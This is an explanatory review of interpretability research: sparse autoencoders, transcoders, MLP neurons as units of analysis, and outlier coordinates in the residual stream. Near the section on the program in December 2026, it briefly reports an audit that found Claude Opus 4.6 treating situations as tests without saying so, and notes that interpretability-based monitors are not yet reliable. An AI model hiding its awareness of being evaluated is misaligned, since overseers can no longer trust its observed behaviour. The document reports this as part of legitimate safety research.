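In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. They run the prompt, replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, and add back its errors so that the output stays the same. They also hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from that run. With those fixed, the input to any latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the token embeddings,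 the errors and constant terms. If an early latent has an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a later one, it contributes 1.5 to the later one's input. The researchers then delete the weak contributions and draw the rest as a graph.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a path from Dallas to a group of latents for Texas, and from there to latents that raise the odds of "Austin". Replacing the Texas latents with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, since it takes the attention weights as given, and the error terms remain unexplained.

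Each graph also covers only one prompt. A description of the whole model would have to use the virtual weights alone, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why even a perfect dictionary wouldn't make that possible. Latents share the stream just as neurons do, so interference can produce large virtual weights between unrelated latents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two latents they connect were never active together.

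### What a dictionary leaves out

When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the MLP activations in the one-layer model, the model kept 79 percent of the loss reduction that the MLP provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5 percent. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these figures, because each further percentage point may require more latents than the last.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objected that such percentages understate how much is missing. Suppose deleting a vector raises a model's loss from 2 to 10, and replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to 2.4. The SAE "recovers" 95 percent, but lowering the loss from 2.4 to 2 may have taken most of the model's training. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream made a model about as good as one trained with less than a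 tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute, and studying a circuit would require inserting several.

Leo Gao, who had worked on SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed and called the usual percentages misleadingly large. He added that reconstruction is only one measure of quality, and that the other should be how well people can explain when a latent is active. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thought the point seemed true, but found the conversion into compute hard to do reliably. He guessed that SAEs could still be useful. That would justify using them as tools, but the claim that latents are *the* units of a model is harder to defend if the part they leave out corresponds to most of the model's training compute.

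Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested how many latents mean something on their own by looking at the weights instead of examples of text. They multiplied each latent's write vector by the unembedding to find the ten tokens it promotes most, then checked whether those tokens belonged together, as "frozen", "ice" and "refrigeration" do. About a quarter of the latents passed in two Gemma 2 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the earliest layers and more than half did in the last. These figures depend on where they set the thresholds. The latents that failed aren't necessarily meaningless, since some may respond to recognizable tokens without promoting any, and others may help steer attention in the next layer. But you can't learn what such a latent does from a description of the text that activates it.

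### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

The size of a dictionary affects which latents it contains. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three: one that responded more to letters, one for digits, and one that puzzled them until they decoded the strings and found ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. They called this *feature splitting*. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

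They suggested that the model has some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of what a larger one shows in detail. If so, the right number of latents matters less than it seems. The results fit this interpretation only roughly, because latents sometimes merged as well as split when the dictionary grew.

*Feature absorption*, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to dismiss as a matter of detail. Suppose a model has a direction $s$ for "starts with S" and another, $t$, at right angles to it, for the word "short". When the word appears, the activation is $s + t$. A dictionary with one latent for each direction incurs a penalty of $2\alpha$. If the second latent points along $s + t$ instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself, and the penalty falls to $1.41\alpha$. Training therefore favors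 a "starts with S" latent that is active on most such words but, for no apparent reason, off for "short".

The sparsity penalty, which was supposed to reveal the true directions, causes absorption, in which a general latent stays off where a more specific one is active. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent had similar gaps. It was off for several examples of the prefix "al-", where another latent was active, so anyone using it to detect Arabic would miss them. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, are designed to reduce absorption by making the first part of the dictionary rebuild the activations without the rest, so that general latents can't leave gaps for specific ones to fill.

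Dictionaries trained on the same model also vary with the random seed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders of increasing width and counted the latents that had a strong match in a second training run.

| Latents in the transcoder | With a strong match in another run | Share of all latent activity |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
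| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

The number of matches roughly doubled while the dictionary grew about thirtyfold, so only about 2 percent of latents in the largest transcoder had a match. Most of the latents that did recur were close copies of single MLP neurons. These results are much less encouraging than the correlation of 0.72 in *Towards Monosemanticity*, although that figure came from a one-layer model, a small dictionary and looser matching. Two dictionaries could both be accurate and still divide the same content into different units, but those divisions would then come from the training run rather than the model.

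In the 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the write vectors of the first and found that it could often break latents down further. A latent for Einstein, for instance, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries therefore don't necessarily get closer to a set of basic elements, because some of the extra latents are combinations.

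A defender can reply that a unit needn't be unique to be useful, just as a map can divide a country into provinces or into river basins. On this view, latents should be judged by whether they do better than simpler tools. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 classification tasks, and SAEs did not outperform linear probes fitted by ordinary logistic regression. A probe is therefore probably the better choice for a concept that one can already name and give examples of. The argument for dictionaries is strongest for concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as base64 strings that happen to contain English, because no one would have collected the examples needed to train a probe.

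### The program in December 2026

The two groups that had invested most visibly in dictionaries both changed course. Google DeepMind's team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in 2025. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where progress can be measured. Researchers still used SAEs as tools. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) described how their group at OpenAI had compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, starting with the latents whose activity had changed most. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 included early experiments with SAEs that work on averages over a whole turn of conversation.

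In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team now favored work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also gave the practical reasons that researchers increasingly have to find out why a model misbehaved and that its written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down.

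Lindsey described translating activations into text as one tractable approach. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with an autoencoder that uses ordinary prose in place of a sparse list of latents. One copy of a language model turns a residual stream vector into a description, a second copy turns the description back into a vector, and reinforcement learning trains both to make the result match the original. There is no dictionary, so the text can mention a concept without assigning it to a direction, a latent or a neuron. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

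Training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the descriptions are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

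## The view that MLP neurons are the units

Researchers can study a model's MLP neurons without first training a dictionary, as they must to study latents. Switching off a neuron removes only its own term from the layer's output, so there is no reconstruction error. The rotation argument left neurons as candidates because their axes are special. A second argument for them is that a neuron computes something, whereas a direction in the residual stream only carries information.

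Suppose one direction in the stream has strength $a = 1$ when the previous word was "social", and another has strength $b = 1$ when the current word is "security". Otherwise both are 0. A neuron that reads both directions and subtracts a constant computes

$$\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

which is 1 when both words are there and 0 in every other case. No dot product with the stream can do this. If it gives 0 for each word alone, it also gives 0 for the two together, because the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. The neuron can then write "social security" to the stream as a new direction. An account of a model purely in terms of directions would list what the stream holds after each layer without explaining how it got there. (A transcoder's latents also compute, but they are substitutes for the neurons and may reach the same output by different steps.)

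Thousands of neurons write to the residual stream at once, and what each one adds doesn't have to mean anything on its own. So we need experiments to find out whether single neurons can be understood.

### Keys, values and facts

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Mor Geva and colleagues compared each neuron to an entry in a lookup table. The read vector is the key, which matches certain inputs, and the write vector is the value that the layer returns. They studied a 16-layer language model with 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. For ten random neurons in each layer, they collected the 25 passages with the highest activations and asked graduate students to describe any pattern that occurred in at least three passages. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned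 wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while those in the higher layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

Geva and colleagues then multiplied each write vector by the output matrix to see which token it promoted most. In the first ten layers, this token almost never matched the word that followed the neuron's top passage. In the upper layers, it matched for up to 3.5 percent of neurons, against 0.0004 percent by chance. This shows a real connection between what some neurons read and what they write, though the test found none for the great majority. In at least 68 percent of cases, the token that the whole layer promoted most wasn't the top token of any single active neuron. This fits the lookup table less well, because the layer's top token then depends on how the neurons' outputs combine.

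Damai Dai and colleagues went looking for individual facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the probability $P$ of the right word. To do this, they raised the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value $\bar{h}_i$ and added up the effect along the way:

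$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar{h}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{h}_i)}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha.$$

They kept about four neurons per fact, the ones that scored highly for several phrasings of that fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent.

Those effects are moderate for neurons that supposedly store the fact, since most of the probability remains without them. In 2024 Jingcheng Niu and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They found that the same procedure also identifies neurons for choosing between "this" and "these" before a noun, which is a matter of grammar, not world knowledge. Edits to the neurons were often too weak to change the model's answer, and those that did change it often failed to carry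 over when the researchers stated the same fact in reverse. They concluded that the neurons hold patterns of word use that help to express a fact but don't amount to knowledge of it.

Later work suggests that facts involve more neurons than Dai and colleagues found. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact could therefore be spread across many neurons and still be understood by examining them one at a time.

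### Neurons with recognizable jobs

Gurnee and colleagues found the French neuron in a more systematic search. They trained *sparse probes*, linear classifiers that may use only $k$ neurons, on more than 100 features in ten categories. If a probe with $k = 1$ does nearly as well as one with many neurons, the feature has something close to its own neuron. Middle layers often had such neurons for properties of the context, like its language, while many features in early layers, like "social security", needed a combination of neurons. Probes needed fewer neurons on average in larger models, but this varied by feature. Some features gained their own neuron as the model grew, some split into finer features, and others hardly changed.

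If neurons are the units of a kind of model, and not accidents of one training run, some should reappear in models trained from different random seeds. Wes Gurnee and colleagues tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), using five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in the seed. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and looked for each neuron's closest match in the other models. As a baseline, they applied a random rotation to the other model's neurons, which mixes them together, and measured how well the best mixture matched. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons had a match that clearly beat the baseline. Most of these had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular letter, position in the text, part of speech or topic.

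The rotated baseline makes this good evidence that the axes matter for those neurons, as the MLP's lack of rotation symmetry would suggest. But at least 95 percent of neurons have no strong counterpart in another model. One-to-one matching is a strict test, since a model with a single neuron for French would fail it against a model with two more specialized ones. Even so, if neurons are the units, most of them are specific to one model.

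Some of the universal neurons act on other parts of the model. A few write a direction that causes an attention head to attend to the first token of the text, which gives it almost nothing to copy, so the head is effectively switched off. Studies of other model families have found more neurons of this kind, whose functions would be missing from a list of concepts.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional*, Elena Voita and colleagues studied the OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron contributes exactly zero. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons were never active on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the remaining neurons in those layers responded to one token or short phrase. Their write vectors often lowered the score of the token that had activated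 them, which suggests that they remove information about the current token from the stream to make room for a prediction of the next one. Elhage and colleagues had suspected such deletion in 2021. Other neurons responded only to position. In the smaller models, some of these were active within a certain range of positions regardless of the text, while the larger models encoded position less explicitly.

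In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues explained a type of neuron that had seemed to do nothing. These *entropy neurons* sit in the last layers and have large write vectors, but the write vectors lie mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. They affect the logits through the final normalization. Suppose the stream has two entries, and the unembedding uses only the first to give two possible next tokens the logits $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$. If the stream is $(3, 0)$, dividing by its length gives $(1, 0)$. The logits are 2 and $-2$, and the first token gets a probability of 98 percent. If an entropy neuron then adds $(0, 4)$, the stream becomes $(3, 4)$, which normalizes to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The logits shrink to 1.2 and $-1.2$, and the probability falls to 92 percent, so the neuron has made the model less confident without favoring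 either token.

"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" reports entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It also reports neurons that move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token, which is a sensible fallback when the context gives little guidance. One couldn't discover what either kind of neuron does by reading the text that activates it, or name a concept that it stands for. These neurons are better evidence that neurons are working parts of the model than that each neuron is a feature.

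### How Llama adds

Arithmetic is useful for checking such claims because researchers know the right answer to every problem and can produce as many problems as they like. In the 2025 paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B relied on around 1.5 percent of the MLP neurons in each layer to produce answers. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One in layer 24, for example, was active in subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180. For $226 - 68$, that neuron and another for results ending in 8 would together favor 158, 168 and 178, and a few more such rules would single out 158. The researchers called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell more on problems where the rule applied than on others.

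Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B by studying questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds $6 + 8 = 14$ and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of twelve months.

To find where this happens, they searched for the part of the stream that carried each quantity and swapped its contents between prompts. Just before the MLP in layer 18, replacing the month or the number of months separately changed the answer accordingly in over 95 percent of cases. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the month dropped by about 80 points, and the stream held the result instead. They also moved the result from a month question into a plain addition problem. The model then gave the expected sum, such as 14, or occasionally 114, in more than 60 percent of cases,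 and it never gave a month.

The stream represents the sum $n$ in several pairs of numbers, each with its own period $T$:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 20,\ 50,\ 100.$$

Each pair is like the position of a hand that goes around a dial once every $T$ steps. The dial with period 10 shows the last digit, so 14 and 24 look the same on it. On the dial with period 100, 14 and 24 are in different positions, but 14 and 15 are close together. The model uses all the dials at once to determine the sum.

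Feucht and colleagues traced these dials to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer's MLP. The neurons fall into separate groups, and within each group the activations rise and fall with the sum at one period and the write vectors lie in the plane of the matching dial. When the researchers ablated all the other neurons in that MLP, the model still solved 86 percent of addition problems, compared with 95 percent normally. The model also uses the same neurons for questions about weekdays and hours. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) later ranked the layer's neurons by a different method, a gradient-based estimate of each one's effect on the answer. Their top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays.

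This is probably the best case for neurons as units. It covers what the neurons read, what they compute and where they write, and the tests are causal. It also shows that the explanation needs both neurons and directions, since Feucht and colleagues found the neurons by first finding the subspace they write to. However, they had to enlarge the dials tenfold to steer the model to a different sum by turning them, so later layers probably use other information as well.

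The two accounts of arithmetic may be closer than their titles suggest. A neuron with period 10 responds to results with a certain last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a heuristic. The account based on periods also explains how these heuristics fit together.

### Scores for all the neurons

Researchers report the neurons they can make sense of, so a fair test has to cover more than the examples described so far. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI attempted such a test on all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron and had it write a short explanation. They then had GPT-4 use only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

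More than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. By a looser standard, the explanations captured over half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Explanations by people also scored poorly. The method can't show whether a low score means that the neuron has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 failed to find that meaning, or that GPT-4 explained the neuron correctly but simulated it badly.

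High scores are not fully reliable either. Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and colleagues had described the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They often found an obvious theme in the sentences that most activated a unit. When they used sentences from a different source, such as Wikipedia instead of Quora questions, they found a different but equally obvious theme for the same unit. Each collection covers only a narrow range of English. If a unit responds to both legal language and questions about health, a collection without legal texts will show only the questions about health.

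The study's "neurons" were entries of BERT's embedding vectors, which this report calls residual coordinates, so the study isn't direct evidence against MLP neurons. The illusion also appeared for random linear combinations of these entries. The problem lies in interpreting units from their top examples, and it applies to directions and dictionary latents as much as to neurons. Anyone who relies on top examples should at least take them from several sources.

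In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues tested the most confident of the GPT-4 explanations. They treated an explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that mention a certain concept and on no others. Among 300 neurons with top-scoring explanations, only 64 percent of the inputs that activated a neuron fitted its explanation, and the neuron was active on only half of the inputs that did fit. They then copied a neuron's activation from one input to another, but the model hardly ever behaved as if the concept had changed.

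The first result shows that the explanations were inaccurate. The second is harder to interpret, because a correct explanation could fail the test if several neurons have the same effect. Shilov and colleagues give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, where six neurons together make the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six makes almost no difference, but removing all six disrupts most predictions. So a neuron can be part of a mechanism without having much effect by itself, which is still a problem for treating the single neuron as the unit of explanation.

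### One neuron, several patterns

Newer tools give better explanations but still find several patterns per neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to list everything that a neuron's top passages might have in common and another to split the list into single conditions, then clusters similar conditions. A further model revises the explanation for each group to improve its predictions. The average neuron had about five groups in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Scores for the revised explanations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

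The exact counts probably don't mean much, because the first model keeps every plausible cue on purpose and the number of groups depends on the clustering. Whether the patterns in a neuron are related matters more, and we can't tell that from the counts.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, accept that neurons respond to several concepts and propose to separate the concepts by how strongly the neuron activates. They found that each concept tends to produce activations within its own range, with little overlap. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually about 2 for sports and 5 for finance. Setting the neuron to zero to remove finance also affects sports. Their method, NeuronLens, changes the activation only when it falls in the range for finance. In their experiments, this did much less damage to other concepts and to the model's general performance than setting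 the neuron to zero every time.

It is less clear that the model makes the same distinction. The neuron adds the same write vector in both cases, scaled differently. A later ReLU neuron that reads only this output can respond above or below some threshold, but picking out a middle range takes at least two neurons. If later layers treat the ranges as different concepts, that would also be a problem for the view that features are directions, because one direction would carry two features.

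Shone and Dunlap suggest looking at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what activates it. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John, but it promotes the same token in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that every neuron has one meaning, but it weakens an argument that relies only on the variety of a neuron's inputs.

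### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons and that superposition was the wrong explanation for them. Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In*, started the OpenAI project that scored GPT-2's neurons, and now works at the startup Goodfire.

Under superposition, a neuron's meanings are an arbitrary mixture, because the network combines features that rarely occur together. Cammarata instead proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones. In one language model, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

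The best-known example from *Zoom In* was the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Cammarata now interprets it as responding to a V shape that the two share. A Chinese account of the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), adds that flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. These further cases make the interpretation more convincing, because we would have no reason to expect them if the neuron simply responded to a mixture of cats and cars.

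*Zoom In* had also described a car feature that seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. This was the first published circuit offered as an example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car there for later use. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, because of flaws in the architecture and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

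For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Activations in a gated MLP can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or *poles*, separately. In early audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how far the audit extends into weak activations and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tests the claims more formally and accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

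The main difficulty with recursive generalization is that it could explain almost anything, since enough steps can connect nearly any two things after the fact. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers that extends to other yellow things, then to dogs in fields of flowers, and finally to broccoli. The idea becomes testable if it requires the patterns to appear in a particular order during training. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 and followed its least legible neurons, which came to respond to neighboring patterns, as predicted. Similar training histories for a random sample of neurons in a language model would be much stronger evidence than a count of the neurons that seem to have one function.

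The essay had a divided reception. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the study by Huang and colleagues, called the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings is understood. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's, because one could describe most neurons individually and still have almost no idea how they work together.

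inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons that would involve. For 23 open models, the test kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero, with a limit of 2.9 percent on the rise in the model's loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read that many descriptions to explain a single prediction, however clear each one was. The count says nothing about whether the neurons have one job each, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate labeling study to test the 90 percent figure.

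The type of model may also matter. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each MLP layer is split into many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in these models are much less polysemantic than those in ordinary, dense models, whereas Cammarata found the two roughly similar. Part of the difference could come from the measurement, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent clarity came from sorting the inputs.

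In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) suggests that a model can use superposition while neurons remain the units of its MLP layers. Linsefors expects features to share dimensions in the residual stream of a well-trained model, but not in its MLP neurons, because the stream has far fewer dimensions and so needs more compression. If both were in superposition, the interference would produce too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a decomposition of a model's weights in which the MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons. If Linsefors is right, the 2021 division between the stream and the MLP would hold for features as well as for axes. But this is a conjecture, and the toy network that computed absolute values did have superposition in its ReLU neurons when features were rare.

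## Whether training gives the residual stream preferred coordinates

The transformer architecture doesn't make any axis of the residual stream special, but training might still produce weights that give individual coordinates a special role. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because "preferred" can mean several things. A coordinate may have unusual statistics, such as much larger values than the rest. It may recur across separately trained models, rising and falling on the same inputs in each. Or it may track something meaningful, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than an arbitrary direction does. A coordinate can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, it could be very large on every input but carry little information, or appear in two models without anyone being able to interpret it.

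### Outlier coordinates

The evidence for unusual statistics came from an attempt to run large models with 8-bit numbers. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that the usual methods failed in models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, and traced the failure to a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than the others. In models of that size, the outliers affected every layer and 75 percent of token positions. A single passage of text produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates. Setting those six coordinates to zero raised the model's perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for six random coordinates.

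If training ignored the axes, it would be very strange for one coordinate to be 20 times larger than the rest. The squared entries of a unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to one, so a feature that points in a random direction puts about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each coordinate, or 2.8 percent when there are 1,280 coordinates. The entries vary, but the largest is normally only three or four times the typical size. A strong feature in a random direction should therefore change many coordinates slightly. For one coordinate to be 20 times larger than the rest, some feature has to point largely along that axis.

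### The kurtosis test

In 2023 Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in their model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 somewhere in a test batch. (The count is higher than six partly because Dettmers and colleagues counted a coordinate only if its outliers recurred across layers and positions.) Any such threshold is arbitrary, so they also calculated the *kurtosis* of each activation vector $x$, which measures how extreme its largest entries are:

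$$K = \frac{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average entry.

If features point in random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3. A standard way to pick a random direction is to draw each coordinate from a normal distribution and then scale the vector to length one. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and a sum of normally distributed numbers is also normally distributed. Every normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

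Suppose 1,279 entries follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the last entry is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. A random rotation spreads the outlier over all the axes, changing each entry by about $20/\sqrt{1280} \approx 0.56$, and the kurtosis falls back to about 3. A high kurtosis therefore shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, since weaker preferences could leave the distribution looking normal.

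The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3. After the researchers applied a random rotation to them, it was almost exactly 3.

### Training with built-in rotations

LayerNorm depends slightly on the axes, but it does not seem to cause the outliers. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single-scale RMSNorm instead. It performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

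Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a very large one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates. Rotating a trained model hardly changed its predictions, which is evidence against this idea, but precision could still matter during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two further models with fixed random rotations built in.

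In one model, every layer read the residual stream through the same rotation and wrote back through its inverse, so the layers computed in different coordinates from the stream's. In the other, every read and write used a different rotation, so no two layers worked in the same coordinates. Both models trained about as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both.

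The model with the shared rotation still had outliers, however. They were in the vectors that its layers received after the rotation, and were about as extreme as in the ordinary model. With independent rotations, only small traces remained, mostly in early layers. So the outliers form along the axes in which the layers compute, and become large only if the layers share those axes and can build up the outliers together. They also seem unnecessary, since the model without them learned just as well.

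### Why Adam depends on the axes

That left the optimizer. Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v_i$ of its square, and changes the weight in proportion to

$$-\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}},$$

apart from small corrections. Weights with small gradients can therefore move about as far as weights with large ones.

Adam can take a different path when the same loss is written in different axes. On the first step, it in effect divides each component of the gradient by its absolute value. If two weights have the gradient $(3, 4)$, plain gradient descent moves them along the line through $(3, 4)$, while Adam moves them along the line through $(1, 1)$. In the tilted axes $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the same gradient is $(5, 0)$. Gradient descent still follows the same line, but Adam now moves along the first tilted axis, which is the line through $(0.6,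 0.8)$ in the original coordinates rather than the line through $(1, 1)$.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showed that Adam is unaffected by reordering the coordinates or by flipping their signs, since squaring removes the sign, but is affected by general rotations. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys inside each head. The two stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged on the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam their query-key products differed by 56 percent. These tests concern attention heads, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show that it produces outliers in the residual stream.

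Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely remaining cause but did not conclude that it was responsible. In 2024, two other researchers tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which favors no particular coordinate system. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above its expected value with Adam but stayed at about 3 throughout training with SGD.

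This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a small model. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so repeating the comparison at the scale of Dettmers and colleagues' models would take a great deal of compute. The comparison also doesn't show how Adam's separate step sizes produce a few enormous coordinates. Training models with Muon, a newer optimizer, would be a further test. Singh shows that Muon is rotation-equivariant, like SGD, so these models should have milder outliers.

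### Rotating the outliers away

The outliers are a nuisance for engineers, who can use the symmetry to remove them. The simplest way to store each entry of a vector in 8 bits is to divide the range from zero to the largest absolute value into 127 equal steps and round every entry to the nearest step, keeping its sign. A single large entry makes the steps larger, so all the other entries are stored less precisely. If most entries are around 1 and one of them is 20, each step is about 0.16, and every entry with an absolute value below about 0.08 becomes zero.

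Dettmers and colleagues multiplied the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and the rest in 8. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a simple method that used 8 bits throughout raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while theirs kept it at 12.45.

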